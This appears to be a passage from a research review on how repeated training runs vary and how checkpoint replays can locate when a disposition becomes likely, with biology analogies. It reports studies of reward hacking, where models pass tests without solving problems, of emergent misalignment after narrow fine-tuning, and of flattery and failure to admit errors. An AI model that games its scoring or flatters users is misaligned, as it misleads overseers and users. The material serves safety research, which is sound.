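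The differences between models are clearer. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a gap above 3 in both runs, while six models had no significant misalignment in either run. Schreiber and Goldstein link this to model size. Across 13 models, the correlation between the number of weights and the average gap was 0.67, using an estimated size for GPT-4o.

That correlation depends heavily on a few very large models, which differ in family and training. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its Base version have the same number of weights, but their average gaps were 3.74 and 1.82. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion weights, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, though that result was not statistically significant.

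How much the starting model matters also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. Medical advice is closer than code to the test's questions about harm and safety, so some of this misalignment may be the behaviour the models were trained on. The correlation with model size rose to 0.90, but since every model became misaligned, size now predicted only how misaligned each one became.

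Small changes to the data may also affect whether misalignment appears. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. After the researchers normalized the data while keeping its meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Researchers therefore need to describe a narrow dataset exactly before they can say how often it produces emergent misalignment.

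### Variation by length of training

To see when misalignment emerged, Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints from the seven runs that ended misaligned. By the last checkpoint without a significant gap, the model had learned an average of 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task. In five of the seven runs, stopping at that checkpoint would have kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore describe emergent misalignment as a result of training for too long.

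For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant gap was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who used the first run to choose a stopping point would have stopped the second too late. Even a checkpoint without a significant gap may still have been unsafe, because the test could have missed a small effect.

Stopping training early did not work for runs on medical advice. Misalignment on the main test appeared about 39 per cent of the way through training, and no run avoided it while keeping 90 per cent of its task performance. Seven runs on insecure code support the claim that misalignment comes late, but the claim does not extend to every narrow dataset.

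These checkpoints show when the behaviour appeared, which may be long after it became likely. In Ferguson and Ofria's lineage A, learning appeared more than 50 steps after its chance of appearing had reached 92 per cent. To find when the behaviour became likely here, researchers would need to run an analytic replay from these checkpoints and from those of runs that ended aligned.

### Different learning schedules

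Training might reach a solution in which the model learns the narrow task equally well but remains broadly aligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it at a high value, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. A temporary rise in the learning rate can move a model from one low-loss region to another.

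The researchers then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a better alignment score and a lower training loss than the other. The table shows the largest score advantage they found on a set of questions about harmful behaviour, scored from 0 to 100.

| Number of questions | Largest advantage in alignment score |
|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 points |
| 50 | 9.1 points |
| 100 | 4.1 points |
| 320 | 1.5 points |

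One schedule seemed to produce a much better aligned model when tested on 24 questions, but the advantage almost disappeared on 320. The model from each run answered every question 100 times, so randomness in the answers is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points. The runs may have differed on particular questions, and these differences may have cancelled out in the larger set, as they did in the overall refusal rates of Chang and colleagues' models.

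Training loss predicted alignment much better than the choice of schedule did. With all 320 questions, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84, so runs that fitted the harmful advice more closely tended to be more misaligned. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment appears late, because the loss can keep falling after a model has nearly mastered the task.

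The search covered one model and one dataset, and it varied the schedule instead of repeating each schedule with several seeds. It suggests that changing the schedule doesn't easily produce a better solution, but it can't show how often ordinary repeats would produce one. Zhang and colleagues also note that the runs could lie in separate low-loss regions that all produce misalignment, and they did not measure the loss barriers between the runs.

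### Shared internal features

If separate runs become misaligned through the same parts of a model, the mechanism may be repeatable even when the amount of misalignment varies. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. All three gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of unrelated prompts. Because this model has only 3 billion weights, Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment was consistent only above 200 billion weights does not apply to every kind of data.

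For each copy, Haseeb and Tahir measured the average difference in internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers. They then transferred the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model, and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the model's activity in the misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number in common would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001.

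The researchers tested whether the heads affected behaviour by replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those the heads would have had in the original model. As a comparison, they did the same with random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
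| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Transferring their outputs from one copy to another restored on average between 59 and 119 per cent of the heads' original effect on the receiving model's preference for misaligned answers.

These results support a shared mechanism across datasets, but they come from only one run per dataset, and the behavioural tests used only nine prompts. All three copies started from the same checkpoint, which may already have contained the heads that fine-tuning would use. The method could also have increased the overlap, because the researchers used example answers written by the copy trained on medical advice for all three copies.

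Fine-tuning runs with different seeds also seem to produce similar internal changes. In a small informal check, three fine-tuning runs of a Llama model shared 145 of the 200 internal features that changed most, and three runs of a Qwen model shared 158. The runs of each model started from the same pretrained weights, as in Haseeb and Tahir's experiment. A different pretraining run might lead to a different mechanism.

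Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the starting model matters. They used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning on harmful data to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Their predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in misalignment between questions.

### Feedback in reinforcement learning

Runs that fine-tune for a full pass over a fixed dataset all train on the same examples, though in different orders. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored answers, so each run generates part of its own training data. A behaviour that does not appear in those answers cannot be rewarded.

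Suppose a model cheats in 1 per cent of its answers and writes 64 answers at the first training step. The chance that at least one of them cheats is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47 per cent. If cheating earns a high score, about half of all runs would begin to reinforce it at that step. The models in those runs would then cheat more often at the next step, which would give training more cheating to reward. With 16 answers, the chance of at least one cheating answer at the first step falls to 15 per cent.

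Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because the model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model might make a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how much the timing of reward hacking varies. They ran reinforcement learning 325 times on coding problems with known loopholes, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. The runs covered 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, problem order and training settings. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its answers.

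A model that cheated more before training did not always reach the onset of hacking earlier, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. Deng and colleagues ran eight of the recipes with ten seeds each. They repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used one group to predict the median onset in the other. The predictions were off by 23.5 per cent on average, so five runs gave only a rough estimate of when hacking would take over.

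The researchers also built a simulator of the feedback. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer. At each step it draws random answers from these probabilities and updates them:

S(t+1) ∝ α(B(t)) × S(t) + β(B(t))

Here S(t) is the set of probabilities at step t and B(t) is the batch of answers drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

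With α and β fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3 per cent. Its predictions were more accurate than estimates from five real runs, partly because it could simulate 100 runs for each recipe. The simulator's randomness comes mainly from the answers it draws, so its accuracy supports the idea that chance in early answers contributes to the differences in onset timing.

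Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to find better orders for the same set of problems, which let training run 96.6 per cent longer before hacking took over. Putting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse. The timing of hacking therefore depends on problem order as well as on chance differences between runs.

### Ten runs with a known loophole

Feedback can also amplify small differences without any randomness from sampling answers. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a language model with only about 100,000 weights to multiply single digits. There were 64 problems and only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the scoring program accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer.

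The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. They measured the hack fraction, the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over the problems. Before reinforcement learning, it was about 0.13. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, the fraction fell to an average of 0.025 over ten seeds. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, five of the ten runs finished between 0.02 and 0.08, four between 0.14 and 0.22, and one at 0.56.

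Five runs ended below the starting average for hacking and five above it, so a researcher with only one run could have reported either a decrease or an increase. The average, 0.16, suggests that training slightly increased hacking, but without the run at 0.56 it would be 0.11.

The number of problems with the same loophole matters because training on one problem changes the weights the model uses for all of them. Training makes a wrong answer more likely on every problem when one problem accepts it, and less likely on every problem when one rejects it. In a simplified version of Li and colleagues' analysis, the wrong answer becomes more likely overall while the share of problems that accept it is larger than the share of the model's answers that earn a reward. A wrong answer that works on 80 per cent of problems would therefore become more likely at first, then less likely once the model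 earned a reward more than 80 per cent of the time.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave each problem its own weights, so that learning on one could not affect the others. The number of problems with the same loophole then made almost no difference.

These runs used exact averages over all possible answers instead of random samples, so the spread must come from another difference between the runs, such as their starting weights. The spread also depended on the learning rate. An increase in hacking was about as likely as not at the original rate, but when the researchers tripled it, all ten runs with the universal loophole ended with more hacking, by an average of 0.60. The 95 per cent range for the true probability of an increase at the higher rate is 69 to 100 per cent.

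### Comparing runs instead of answers

Reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, much as training on insecure code can. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether first training models on documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable would prevent the broader misalignment. These models approved of hacking more, but after they learned to hack, they became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents.

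The researchers scored four runs with the documents and five without. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the first group and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the second, so the groups did not overlap. If the documents made no difference, all 126 ways to choose which four of the nine scores belong to the first group would be equally likely. The real grouping gives the largest difference, so the permutation test's p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, the lowest possible with nine runs.

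Each run produced many answers, but Jose and Stastny reduced each run to one score before the test because answers from the same run share chance effects. They warn that treating such answers as independent can underestimate run-to-run variation. Pooling the answers could have given a much smaller p-value.

The result is evidence that the two groups of reinforcement-learning runs differ. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the documents in general, because all four runs seem to have started from one model trained on them. A separate run of the document training might have produced a model that responded differently, and researchers would have to repeat that stage to measure this.

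### Traits that training rewards and traits it ignores

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show how misleading a single run can be. They trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation, write out its reasoning, and decide whether to speak or stay silent. They wanted to know how far the decision depended on the content of the reasoning. To measure this, they either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with meaningless text of the same length:

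dependence = share of decisions changed by meaningless text − share changed by cutting the reasoning

Before reinforcement learning, the shares were 0.403 and 0.277, which gives a dependence of 0.126. The researchers then trained the model with two reward methods, with three seeds for each.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 | 0.091 |
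| Correct decisions, with a bonus for depending on the reasoning | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.024 |

With the first reward, the sign of the result changed between seeds. All six values were statistically significant in tests across prompts. Those tests show that a particular trained model has the property, but not that the reward method produces it. The two means differ by 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.055, so three runs of each method do not establish a difference.

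By contrast, repeated runs agreed closely in *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used two reinforcement learning methods to train a model with 35 billion weights to carry out machine-learning projects. One method rewarded only the success of the finished project, and the other also rewarded useful individual steps. They ran each method three times from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, changing the task order and the sampled answers.

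| Reward | Success with each seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 48.0%, 46.8%, 48.8% | 47.9% | 1.0 points |
| Final success and individual steps | 69.2%, 68.0%, 68.8% | 68.7% | 0.6 points |

The difference of about 21 points is far larger than the variation between seeds, so three runs of each method are enough to support it for this checkpoint. The small standard deviations are less certain. Each percentage comes from 250 attempts, and if these were independent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 3 points. All the models attempted the same 25 tasks with the same evaluation seeds, which probably made the results more alike. Three runs may also have agreed closely by luck.

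One explanation for the contrast is that repeated runs vary less in traits that training rewards. Yu and colleagues measured the trait they had rewarded, whereas Mendi and Bent's first method rewarded correct decisions whether or not the model depended on its reasoning. Their second method did reward a rough measure of dependence, and its three runs varied less. Lenski's bacteria also varied far less in their growth on glucose, which was in their flasks, than on sugars that were not. But the two machine-learning experiments also used different models, tasks and measurements, and nobody has tested this explanation by repeating one training method and comparing rewarded with unrewarded traits in the same runs.

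## How to design and read a replay of a learned disposition

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared a rewarded and an unrewarded trait in the same runs. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to report when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs, the models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the test puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. This supports the idea that repeated runs vary less in traits that training rewards.

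A trait can be repeatable across runs even when the reward does not depend on it. In another test, models learned to begin some answers with "Thanks for the question", which had no effect on the reward. The phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs when nothing in the prompt showed where it belonged. When a marker in the prompt showed this, all 20 runs followed the rule at least 99 per cent of the time.

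Feng and colleagues also restarted training from saved states. Their methods fit well with Ferguson and Lalejini's general guide to replays of evolving computer programs.

### The five steps

Ferguson and Lalejini divide a replay experiment into five steps, which have close counterparts in training.

| Step | With evolving programs | With a model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Pick an outcome and a population that reached it | Define the disposition and a test for it, and pick a run that acquired it |
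| Record | Save the population at several generations | Save complete checkpoints at several steps |
| Replay | Evolve many copies from each saved generation, each with a new seed | Train many copies from each checkpoint, each with a new seed |
| Measure | Count the copies that reach the outcome | Give every finished model the same test and count those with the disposition |
| Analyse | Look for large changes between neighbouring generations | Look for large changes between neighbouring checkpoints |

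The definition in the first step needs a threshold, which researchers should set before they see any replays. For example, a model might count as flattering if it endorses a user's wrong answer on at least half of 500 fixed questions. With 500 independent answers, the standard error near that threshold is about 2 percentage points, so the test will misclassify few models unless many have rates close to 50%.

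Replaying only from the points where a model visibly improved can fail, and Ferguson and Lalejini's demonstration shows why. They evolved 1,000 populations of small programs to classify a number as small, large or neither, and only three populations produced a perfect solution. They then ran 100 replays from every generation of those three, up to the generation in which the solution appeared.

In the first population, the best program's score rose from 48 to 75 per cent at generation 28, but the chance of eventual success changed little. At generation 39 that chance jumped from 1 to 40 per cent while the best score stayed at 75. In the second population, the chance jumped from 5 to 62 per cent as the score rose by one point. The third showed that the chance can also fall substantially as a population evolves. A falling training loss or a rising test score is therefore a poor guide to when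 a disposition became likely, so the first set of checkpoints should be evenly spaced.

Replays show when a change happened but not what caused it. In the first population, the main lineage had no mutation at generation 39, so the cause must be elsewhere in the population. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend then running engineered replays, in which researchers change the starting state or the settings. Ferguson did this when testing neighbouring mutations separately and together. In AI training, researchers could remove some documents after a checkpoint, or give one run's batches to another run. Ordinary replays from the same point serve as the baseline.

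### What to restore besides the weights

A replay should differ from the original run only in the chance events the researchers choose to redraw. If the checkpoint leaves something out, the replay also differs in that respect.

| Component | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Optimizer state, such as running averages of recent gradients | The first updates after the restart have the wrong size and direction |
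| Learning-rate schedule and step counter | The model may repeat an early phase with large updates |
| Position in the data | The model meets some examples twice and others never |
| Random-number states and numerical settings | Researchers can't reproduce the original run to check their setup |
| In reinforcement learning, the scoring program, mix of prompts and environment | The same behaviour may earn a different reward |

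*When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (Mitra, 2026) measured the effect of interrupting training. When Mitra restored a small language model's complete state after every pause, the results matched uninterrupted training exactly. When Mitra reset the optimizer's averages at frequent pauses, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about 0.75 from 24.9. In image classifiers, restarting the data loader after each pause changed the order of the examples and added noise to the results.

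A run's position in the data can be hard to save, because the data loader may hold documents that it has only partly processed. *Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that processes those documents again after a restart and discards whatever the model has already received. Even a checkpoint that includes random-number states may not reproduce a run exactly. The one in *GeneSpeak-FP* (2026) can't, partly because some of the data sampling depended on information outside the checkpoint.

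A good check is to restore a checkpoint, change nothing, and compare the resulting run with the original. *SOLAR* (2026) reports a demanding version of this check. The researchers deliberately disrupted a run by multiplying its learning rate by eight, then went back to a checkpoint. The restored run received the same examples as the original and matched its course to within 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Reinforcement learning adds more to restore. *RLAX* (2025) lists prompt sampling, scoring results, and the record of which model version produced each answer. When the model acts as an agent, its environment must be restored too. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a log of the agent's actions does not bring back the files it changed or the programs it left running. In one of their tests, an artificial memory error misled a model into working on memory use, and it never reached the real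 bug. Their system saves the files and running programs together, at the same point in the conversation. It can't restore a remote service that the agent has altered, so replays of agents are best run in closed environments.

The records should show where each run came from. In *AutoRL* (2026), every resumed run stores the name of its parent run and checkpoint. The checkpoints in *CropCop* (2026) contain a fingerprint of the settings, to stop a resumed run from "silently becoming a different experiment".

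Researchers sometimes have only part of a training state, such as a public checkpoint without the optimizer's averages. Escondo and Ferguson studied the equivalent problem in evolution by starting replays from random samples of a population. On average, the samples slightly underestimated potentiation. Estimates from smaller samples depended more on which organisms were included, and an estimate from a 1 per cent sample could be far too high or too low. The same concern applies to training methods that keep a store of past answers, if the checkpoint preserves only some of them. Researchers should then draw several samples from the store and treat every checkpoint alike. Nobody knows in general which way a missing component will bias a disposition.

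### What each choice of seeds isolates

A single seed often controls several factors. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for example, the fine-tuning seed sets both the data order and the initial values of a small set of added weights. Researchers can separate the effects of such factors by giving each its own seed and training with different combinations of the seeds, as Dodge and colleagues did with BERT.

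Feng and colleagues changed different sources of chance in separate experiments.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Runs | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt order and sampled answers | Starting model, data and settings | 20 | 26–90% |
| Rounding, through the way the software divided each batch | Seed and prompt order | 6 | 19–85% |
| Answers sampled after step 150 of 300 | Complete state at step 150 and prompt order | 10 | 11–88% |
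| Nothing | Everything | 5 | Identical |

The identical reruns rule out uncontrolled GPU differences as an explanation for the other results. The replays from step 150 show that the disposition was not yet settled halfway through that run. However, they had the widest spread of the eight sets of replays, four of which measured the use of a neutral phrase. The median standard deviation within a set was 10 percentage points.

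Replays of the same run from step 240 ended between 18 and 53 per cent. The narrower range may mean that the disposition was settling, but these replays also had only 60 steps to diverge, compared with 150 for those started earlier. Stopping every replay at the same total number of training steps, as Ferguson and Lalejini recommend, gives the right probability for the original experiment. To learn whether the state itself had become more stable, researchers would need another set of replays, trained for 150 steps after step 240.

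A replay that tests the effect of data order should normally reshuffle only the examples that the original run had not used before the checkpoint. Reshuffling the whole dataset would repeat some examples and omit others.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team fine-tunes one pretrained model 20 times for 10,000 steps each, using a new data order each time. One of the 20 models flatters its users, by the definition given earlier. The team has complete checkpoints from that run and trains 20 replays from each of four of those checkpoints, all ending at step 10,000.

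| Checkpoint | Replays that flatter | Estimated potentiation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1–25% |
| Step 4,000 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1–32% |
| Step 6,000 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 41–85% |
| Step 8,000 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75–99.9% |

These are exact binomial intervals. Each excludes any probability that would give a count at least as high as the one observed, or at least as low, less than a 2.5 per cent chance of occurring.

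The critical window is between steps 4,000 and 6,000, where the estimate rises by 55 points. A rise this large would be very unlikely if potentiation had not changed (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.0008). The team compared three neighbouring pairs of checkpoints, so a cautious correction triples the p-value to about 0.002. The rise from 13 to 19 is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.04 before correction. The useful finding is when the estimate rose, since some rise was bound to appear in a run chosen because it ended in flattery.

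Twenty replays are enough here because the change is large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two probabilities p₁ and p₂ at the usual significance level, the number of replays needed from each checkpoint is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

By this formula, distinguishing 10 from 60 per cent requires 11 replays, 10 from 30 per cent requires 59, and 40 from 60 per cent requires 95. The formula somewhat underestimates the number needed when n is small.

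To narrow the window, the team replays from the window's midpoint and keeps the half with the larger change. It can create the missing checkpoints by rerunning the original run from step 4,000 with the same seed and saving more often.

| New checkpoint | Replays that flatter | Remaining window |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5,000 | 3 of 20 | 5,000–6,000 |
| Step 5,500 | 14 of 20 | 5,000–5,500 |
| Step 5,250 | 12 of 20 | 5,000–5,250 |
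| Step 5,125 | 2 of 20 | 5,125–5,250 |

Four rounds of bisection, or 80 replays, narrow the window from 2,000 steps to 125. Testing every 125th step would have taken 300 replays. However, bisection can miss a rise that soon reverses, and an unlucky count can send the search into the wrong half. Fresh replays from steps 5,125 and 5,250 would guard against the second problem.

The team can now swap the batches inside the window. It starts from the step 5,125 state of either the flattering run or one of the 19 others, and controls which batches the model trains on for the next 125 steps. After that, every replay continues with a new random data order.

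| State at step 5,125 | Next 125 steps | Replays that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering run | Original batches | 12 of 20 |
| Flattering run | Same examples, reordered in each replay | 11 of 20 |
| Flattering run | New random batches | 2 of 20 |
| Other run | Batches from the flattering run | 3 of 20 |
| Other run | New random batches | 1 of 20 |

Reordering the examples made little difference, so their exact order within the window probably isn't essential. Replacing them removed most of the effect, but the model still trained on the original examples later in those replays, so this result is evidence about their timing. The team would have to remove the examples from the data altogether to find out whether flattery requires them.

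The original batches raised potentiation by 50 points in the flattering run but only 10 in the other. The 40-point difference has a standard error of about 16, which is fair evidence that the batches work only after a suitable history. The new gene arrangement in the citrate population likewise worked well only alongside certain earlier mutations. The evidence would be stronger if the team used several of the other 19 runs, because the one it chose may be unusually resistant.

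### When the disposition never appears

Suppose a team trains *n* models and none of them has the disposition. If its true probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without the disposition | Highest probability still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
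| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five clean runs are therefore compatible with a disposition that appears in almost half of runs. The bound also applies only to the state and regime the team tested. Fifty-nine clean replays from one pretrained checkpoint provide no evidence about a second pretraining run on the same data.

An analytic replay also can't locate a change in an outcome's probability if no replay from any checkpoint produces that outcome, because the estimate is then zero at every checkpoint.

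### Run-to-run variation and measurement noise

Two runs can receive different scores even when the models behave the same, because each score comes from a limited test. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured this with controllers that learned to put a ball in a basket with a robot arm. Each test had ten attempts from fixed positions. Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice in 12 cases, and the two scores differed by an average of two successes.

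Retesting supported one difference between seeds and cast doubt on another. With one training method and 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded six times and the other failed all ten attempts, then failed all ten again when retested. That difference probably reflects the trained models. With 200 demonstrations, the seeds succeeded three and seven times, but the better one succeeded only twice when retested six days later, so that difference could easily be noise.

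A nested variance formula separates these sources. Suppose every run answers the same Q prompts, K times each. Then

observed variance between runs = V(run) + V(prompt) ÷ Q + V(answer) ÷ (QK)

Here V(run) is the true variance in the runs' overall tendencies. V(prompt) measures how much runs differ on particular prompts beyond that overall difference, and V(answer) is the variance among one model's repeated answers to one prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly divides variance into three levels, for questions, rewordings and repeated answers, and shows that this division is equivalent to a standard analysis of variance.

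In an invented example, the three variances are 25, 400 and 1,600 in squared percentage points.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Observed variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 25 + 4 + 16 = 45 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 25 + 4 + 1.6 = 30.6 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25 + 0.4 + 1.6 = 27 | 5.2 points |

The last two tests use the same number of answers, but the one with more prompts is more precise. Neither can bring the standard deviation below 5 points, because real differences between the runs account for those 5 points.

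Testing one finished model repeatedly shows how much its scores vary without retraining. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), scores from one frozen model had a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.08 across training seeds, so noise from the language models that did the scoring could account for the entire apparent seed effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, by contrast, the variation between training seeds was about twice the benchmark's sampling error.

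Retesting on the same prompts does not reveal how much of the difference between runs comes from the choice of prompts. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* shows how misleading that part of the difference can be. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. Their seeds had been lucky with particular images and had not produced better models.

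Jordan estimated the true variance by subtracting what independent luck on each of the *n* test images would produce:

true variance = *n*/(*n* − 1) × [variance of the test error − (1/*n*²) × sum of the variances on single images]

The correction reduced the observed standard deviation from 0.149 points to 0.033. But when Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, most of the variation was real, and 2.08 of 2.24 points remained after the correction. For image classifiers, true variation was also much greater on test images that differed from the training data. Tests of dispositions often put models in unfamiliar situations, so differences between seeds may not vanish on a larger test.

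Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next near the end of a run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore averages the scores from the last few checkpoints of each run before comparing seeds.

### Counting runs instead of answers

Answers from one run share chance effects, as Jose and Stastny pointed out, so they are not independent evidence about a training method. In Feng and colleagues' 20 runs, the models together failed on about 5,600 test answers and admitted 63 per cent of the failures. The runs' admission rates had a standard deviation of 18.5 percentage points, so the standard error for the training method is 18.5 ÷ √20, or about 4.1 points. Treating the answers as independent would give a standard error of about 0.65 points and make the result look six times more precise than it is.

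The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim about one finished model, the unit can be an answer or an attempt, provided the analysis accounts for repeated use of the same prompts. Cowling counts attempts, grouped by test, and warns that treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow when results differ between tests. For a claim about a training method, each training run counts as one observation.

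In an analytic replay, each replay is one sample for estimating its checkpoint's potentiation, but all the checkpoints come from a single training run. The hypothetical team could run thousands of replays and still know only when flattery became likely in that run. To learn whether flattery usually becomes likely at the same stage, the team would have to replay several runs that acquired it independently.

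## Where AI replays differ from natural histories

The replay method works for model training as well as for bacteria, but the findings from biology apply less readily to training. The citrate experiments differ from a training run in six ways that affect what researchers can infer from repeated runs.

| | Citrate experiments | Model training | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | A clone revived from a frozen sample | Exact weights and optimizer state | Stronger |
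| Source of chance | Mutation and drift | Data order, sampled answers and rounding | Stronger for finding causes, weaker for covering all the possibilities |
| What changes | A population under natural selection | One set of weights under gradient descent | Stronger for measuring potentiation, weaker for applying results from biology |
| Record | A sample every 500 generations | Any checkpoint or batch the developers save | Stronger for those with access |
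| Cost | Slow, but cheap to run in large numbers | Low for small models, very high for large ones | Stronger for fine-tuning, weaker for pretraining |
| Outcome | Growth on citrate | Rate of a behaviour on a chosen test | Weaker |

Every replay from a checkpoint can start from exactly the same numbers, and a complete checkpoint includes everything that affects the rest of training. A frozen bacterial clone, by contrast, has to grow again before the experiment begins, and it can mutate as it grows. It is also only one member of the original population, so the 2008 citrate replays tested clones without the competitors they had in the flask.

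Researchers can repeat every chance event in a training run exactly or redraw only one kind, as Feng and colleagues did. This makes causes much easier to identify than in evolution experiments, where biologists can't give two flasks the same series of mutations. But a new seed changes only what the software randomizes. It doesn't add documents or alter rewards, so a set of seeds covers only a narrow range of the ways training could have gone.

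A useful mutation has to occur in some cell and then survive competition from the rest of the population. Gradient descent computes a helpful direction for all the weights at once, so an improvement reachable by small steps does not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Reinforcement learning is a little closer to natural selection, because the model produces varied answers and training strengthens the high-scoring ones, but all the answers come from one set of weights. The long wait for citrate use therefore does not show how rare a disposition will be in training.

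Training records can be as complete as those of digital organisms, but they are harder to interpret. Ferguson could often trace a jump in potentiation to one mutation, whereas a training step slightly changes billions of weights. Researchers who find the critical step still have to work out which part of the change mattered.

AI replays can take longer than biological ones. The first set of citrate replays lasted about a year and a half, but the third covered 2,800 cultures in 45 days. Doing 2,800 post-training runs on Chang and colleagues' models, at 30 GPU-hours each, would take eight GPUs more than a year.

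AI replays are weakest at measuring the outcome. Bacteria that use citrate well make a flask visibly cloudy, whereas a disposition is measured as a rate that depends on the prompts, the threshold and the judge. In the refusal study, a human audit cut the estimated non-refusal rate by almost half. An error of that size could change how many runs count as having the disposition.

### Convergent evolution as evidence

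Biologists can't rerun the history of mammals or flowering plants, so they look for convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar traits. For example, dolphins and ichthyosaurs, which were extinct marine reptiles, both evolved flippers, which suggests that flippers work well for large swimming animals. Blount and colleagues compare such cases to historical difference experiments, because lineages with different pasts adapt to similar conditions.

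In natural history, we can't count the lineages that could have evolved a trait but didn't. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators faced similar conditions without evolving them. In a replay experiment, researchers would know whether five successes came from ten runs or from 10,000. Blount and colleagues also point out that a list of convergent traits can be set against a list of animals that have no counterpart, such as elephants and chameleons.

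Lineages that converge may also have inherited the same starting point. The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean repeatedly evolved similar body types on different islands, which Beatty and other researchers had taken as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal (2015) disagree in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, because the lizards all began with very similar systems of bodily development, which could have steered them towards the same forms. Their histories were therefore not independent, even though the populations lived on separate islands.

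Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition", meaning that a trait recurs because the lineages share a feature that could easily have been otherwise. They reserve "true convergence" for traits that recur for other reasons. Insects and spiders have evolved to resemble ants more than 70 times, but if the form of ants or of the wider group of jointed-legged animals is an accident, this is weak evidence about other possible histories of life. Many swimming animals share a streamlined shape. They resemble each other less closely, but the shape is better evidence because it appears in animals with very different body plans.

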